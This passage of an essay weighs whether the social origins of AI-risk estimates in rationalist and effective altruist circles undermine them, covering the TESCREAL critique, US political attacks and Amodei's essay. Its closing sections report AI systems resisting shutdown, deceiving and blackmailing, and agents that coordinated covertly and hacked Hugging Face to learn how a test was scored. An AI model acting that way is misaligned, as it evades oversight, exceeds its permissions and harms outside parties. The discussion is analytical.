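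Some philosophers think that learning a belief from a community need not count against it. Ronald Dworkin held that someone with good reasons for a belief can count it as luck that their upbringing inclined them towards it. Vavova objects that by this standard a person could keep a belief after learning that a hypnotist had implanted it. Another reply is that the same evidence can rationally support more than one conclusion, so two people with different priors might both be reasonable. Vavova answers that even then people can violate their own standards. For example, a rationalist who counts one essay three times because three friends repeated it has reasoned badly by rationalist standards.

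White suspects that worries about the origins of beliefs are really about something else, usually disagreement. On his account, Maya should be troubled that LeCun and others who know the arguments put the risk far lower, but how she met her friends gives her no further reason for doubt. Vavova disagrees, arguing that if a dictator had brainwashed a whole population, nobody would dissent, yet people would still have reason to distrust their beliefs once they found out. If White is right, critics could ignore the group houses and the Solstice and point to the experts who disagree. On Vavova's view, evidence about how a group reasons counts separately, even if every expert gave the same estimate.

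### The same test for low estimates

People with low estimates can also be influenced by their friends and employers. Some work in laboratories where everyone treats extinction as science fiction. Others work for companies whose value depends on continued AI development, or belong to accelerationist circles, where people want AI developed as fast as possible and regard worry as an obstacle. The loudest opponents of the rationalist and effective altruist communities have interests too. David Sacks, who has attacked these communities while serving as Donald Trump's AI adviser, came from venture capital, and Elon Musk owns a company that competes with Anthropic.

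Suppose Dev estimates 0.1%, then discovers that his colleagues' scorn may have shaped his view. He thinks there is a 50% chance that it did, and that a fair weighing would then have given him 5%. His average is about 2.6%, roughly 25 times his original estimate. The same doubt nearly halved Maya's estimate but raised Dev's, because averaging a tiny probability with a moderate one gives about half the moderate one. If Dev thought that a fair weighing would have given 0.2%, his estimate would barely move. But anyone who uses the debunking argument against 20% has to accept that it can also raise very low estimates, and 0.01% is hard to defend if there is even a small chance that the person who holds it has misjudged.

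The two social influences needn't be equally bad. In one of Vavova's variations on Cohen's story, he knows that either Oxford or Harvard has hired a cook who puts a delusion-inducing drug in the food, but not which. He and his counterpart at Harvard should then both lose confidence. In another, he has reason to believe that W. V. Quine, Harvard's leading critic of the distinction, was far more charismatic than Oxford's A. J. Ayer, and that students in small, concentrated departments follow their teachers more. He could then worry less than the Harvard students.

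By that standard the communities do worse than academic machine learning in one way. They are smaller, many of their members live and work together, and a few figures have great personal authority. Academics are scattered across the world and mostly don't know one another's p(doom). But most of them had given the question little thought, so their independence doesn't give their estimates a good basis. Neither group's surroundings are neutral, and showing that the other's are worse takes evidence about how people there form their estimates.

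### The TESCREAL critique

The best-known attack on the communities' ideas is a 2024 paper by Gebru and Torres on what they call the TESCREAL bundle, and it is mostly not about whether anyone's estimate is accurate. The acronym stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to use technology to give people much longer lives and new abilities, and the next three movements have related visions of a future transformed by technology.

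*The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, is about how AGI became a dominant goal in AI and what motivates people to build it. Gebru and Torres trace the values behind that goal to the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. They argue that racist, ableist and other discriminatory attitudes from that tradition remain widespread among people trying to build AGI. In their view, these people produce systems that harm marginalised groups and concentrate power, and use the language of "safety" to evade accountability. They urge researchers to build systems for defined tasks, for which safety protocols are possible.

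They are writing about what drives a race, so it is unfair to read them as claiming that every AI researcher is a transhumanist. Globaia's summary of the paper notes that many people who work on AI don't know how close they are to these ideologies, and that not everyone associated with the ideologies holds all of the views. In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, Brennan asks whether the label is informative at all. It is of little use for predicting someone's p(doom), since it covers both people who want to build superintelligence as soon as possible and people who want governments to ban it.

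Even if Gebru and Torres are right about the motives, it wouldn't follow that AI is safe. Someone who believed that utopians were racing to build a machine they couldn't control would have reason to worry more, and Torres does call the AI race "out-of-control". But if executives would warn of extinction whatever they believed, because it makes their product sound powerful or diverts attention from present harms, then their warnings are no evidence of danger. That argument is about why people say AI is dangerous, and it would take separate evidence to show why they believe it. It also doesn't apply well to anonymous surveys or to employees who resign.

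Torres now counts Dario Amodei as a believer, citing a *New York Times* profile of November 2026. According to the profile, after reading Kurzweil, Amodei told a friend at Princeton in 2007 that the Singularity might come within their lifetimes, and Yudkowsky's work also shaped his outlook. The profile is good evidence of where some of his ideas came from, but weaker evidence that he accepted them uncritically, since he spent part of 2013 arguing with Yudkowsky in person about whether they were right.

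### The charge in American politics

Politicians and their allies have made a much cruder version of the argument. In November 2025 Sacks blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex", which, according to Fortune (2025), he portrayed as a $1 billion plot paid for by effective altruist billionaires.

*Welcome to the AI doom wars* (Ough, 2026) reports that Musk called the affair over Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 a "psy op". He was replying to Parker Thayer, a researcher who had found that well-known "doomers" spread Coxon's post in its first minutes, and that they and Anthropic shared backers. Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn have both invested in the company and both fund AI safety work. Thayer suspected a campaign to help Democrats "regulate AI into oblivion". Other critics thought the AI companies wanted public alarm because it excites investors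 and leads to rules that only rich incumbents can afford to follow. These theories are hard to reconcile, because Anthropic would gain nothing from rules that destroyed its business.

Thayer may be right that friends helped to spread the post, but that would help explain how many people saw it, not whether Coxon was right. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares the post's more than 100 million views with 6.1 million for Jan Leike's similar post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 and about a million for Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026. He attributes much of the difference to the public having turned against data centres in the meantime, while the newsletter Obsolete points to the news about Hugging Face. Lichtenberg also cites Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's idea of an availability cascade, in which a claim comes to seem more plausible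 because people keep hearing it. Such a cascade can amplify a true warning as easily as a false one, so neither the number of views nor organised sharing is evidence about whether AI will kill anyone.

Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, makes the debunking argument about Coxon. Ben Goertzel, a longtime AGI researcher, first thought the story was about a programmer alarmed by his own work. He then learned that before working on large language models, Coxon had been a fellow at Newspeak House, a "college of political technology" in London, in 2021, and had reportedly received a scholarship from Moskovitz's foundation in 2022. Some of this is second-hand, and Goertzel calls the exact amount of the scholarship "online gossip". He accepts that Coxon's worry seems heartfelt, but thinks Coxon interpreted everything he saw inside the companies in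 effective altruist terms.

If Goertzel has the history right, Coxon was not a neutral engineer converted by the work alone. But he then spent about three years building these models, which could have reassured him and evidently didn't. He also left two months before his shares vested, which would be odd if he wanted publicity. Joe Benton, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called his account "broadly accurate". Benton and the others who backed Coxon work on safety, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement from people with no interest in the subject, but it makes it hard to believe that Coxon invented the account.

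Duncan (2026), in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, argues that the public has to understand the subculture before it can weigh the warning. By Vavova's rule, the workshops he writes about, which former participants describe as coercive, are a good reason to ask how participants came by their beliefs, but members' sex lives, which he also covers, are no reason to doubt their estimates.

Later that month, Trump's allies attacked Amodei. In *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"*, Curi and Caputo (2026) report on a memo they obtained that was circulating in the White House. An outside political adviser to Trump wrote in it that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and named Dario and Daniela Amodei among the people who built the movement's network. The adviser accused the movement of putting "shrimp over families" and brought up abortion and veganism,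 without tying either to Amodei. Amodei was an early supporter of effective altruism but not a founder, though Trump's allies treat him as one. Some of the criticism came from Democrats, including a donor with money in an AI company, who told Curi and Caputo that what effective altruists say about AI safety is "bullshit". Nothing the article quotes from the memo addresses whether AI is dangerous, and a voter's dislike of effective altruists' opinions about shrimp isn't evidence about superintelligence.

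Amodei had criticised doom talk himself, on better grounds. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from January 2026, he warned against "doomerism", meaning the belief that doom is inevitable and, more generally, quasi-religious thinking about AI risk. He wrote that some of the least sensible voices had become the most prominent in 2023 and 2024, often on social media, and had called for extreme actions without the evidence to justify them. He also rejected the claim that training will inevitably make powerful AI systems seek power, calling it a "vague conceptual argument" that rests on many hidden assumptions. In his experience, people who don't build AI systems every day badly underestimate how often clean-sounding stories about AI turn out wrong.

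That last remark is the kind of reason Vavova asks for, because it concerns how well a method of reasoning works and doesn't presuppose that the risk is low. It counts most against people who are nearly certain of doom on theoretical grounds. Amodei still thinks the danger is real, because AI systems develop strange behaviour that their makers don't expect or fully understand. Mowshowitz objected in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that Amodei was dismissing anyone who spoke too plainly in order to look moderate. In September Amodei proposed that AI companies slow down their most advanced research. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak*, thought even that was not enough.

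### Evidence that doesn't depend on the communities

A person can answer the debunking argument by supporting the estimate with evidence that doesn't depend on trusting the communities. For example, they can check whether the communities' early predictions came true.

The record of predictions is mixed. In 2011 Legg told LessWrong that there was an even chance of human-level AI by 2028. Most of the field thought such dates absurd then, but they look far less absurd now. In 2008 Omohundro argued that goal-seeking systems would try to protect themselves unless their designers prevented it, and by 2025 Anthropic's researchers had seen models disobey commands in order to avoid being shut down. But Garfinkel listed several of Yudkowsky's predictions that had failed, and Cotra predicted much slower progress in algorithms than occurred.

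Amodei's essay describes a subtler error in the classic argument, which assumes a machine that relentlessly pursues one narrow goal. The models his company studies turned out to be more complicated, because they absorb a range of humanlike personalities from the text they learn from. Their bad behaviour has included obsessions, flattery and laziness as well as deception and blackmail. The communities correctly predicted that AI systems would be hard to control, but their explanation was less accurate. Many of their predictions also had no date or probability, so it is easy to count loose matches as successes. A fair score would need a list of predictions, including the critics', drawn up by someone who didn't know the results.

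The behaviour of AI systems is better evidence, because a sceptic can examine it without trusting any rationalist. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while taking a cybersecurity test. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

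The incident supports parts of the argument for catastrophe. Nobody had told the agents to attack an outside company. They did it to achieve another goal, which is roughly what instrumental convergence predicts, and they worked together in a way that their developers had not planned and did not notice in time. This is evidence against the view that AI systems would never do such things outside a contrived demonstration. But hacking was the skill under test, so the attack is less surprising than it would be from agents that were booking flights. Researchers had also known for a decade that programs will exploit whatever earns them a score, as the boat that circled the lagoon did. And the agents were trying to find out how a test was marked, which is very different from trying to stay in power.

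A single event of this kind can't settle how likely extinction is. People who agreed that the break-in was three times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't would still, like Ana and Ben, have very different estimates. Someone who started at 0.1% would move to 0.3%, someone at 5% to about 14%, and someone at 25% to 50%.

It also matters how often agents behave well. Companies run them on enormous numbers of tasks, and a serious break-in once in a billion runs means something different from one in a thousand. The attack doesn't show whether people could stop a far more capable system that was trying to resist them.

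A frightening event can lower the risk of catastrophe. Curi and Caputo report that Altman, Hassabis and Musk all called for slowing AI development after agents hacked outside companies. If governments and companies act on such calls, someone could reasonably conclude that AI is harder to control than they had thought but that catastrophe is less likely. If break-ins keep getting more serious despite real efforts to prevent them, low estimates will become hard to defend. High estimates will also become hard to defend if much more capable agents stay within their limits for several years while testers try to catch them breaking those limits.
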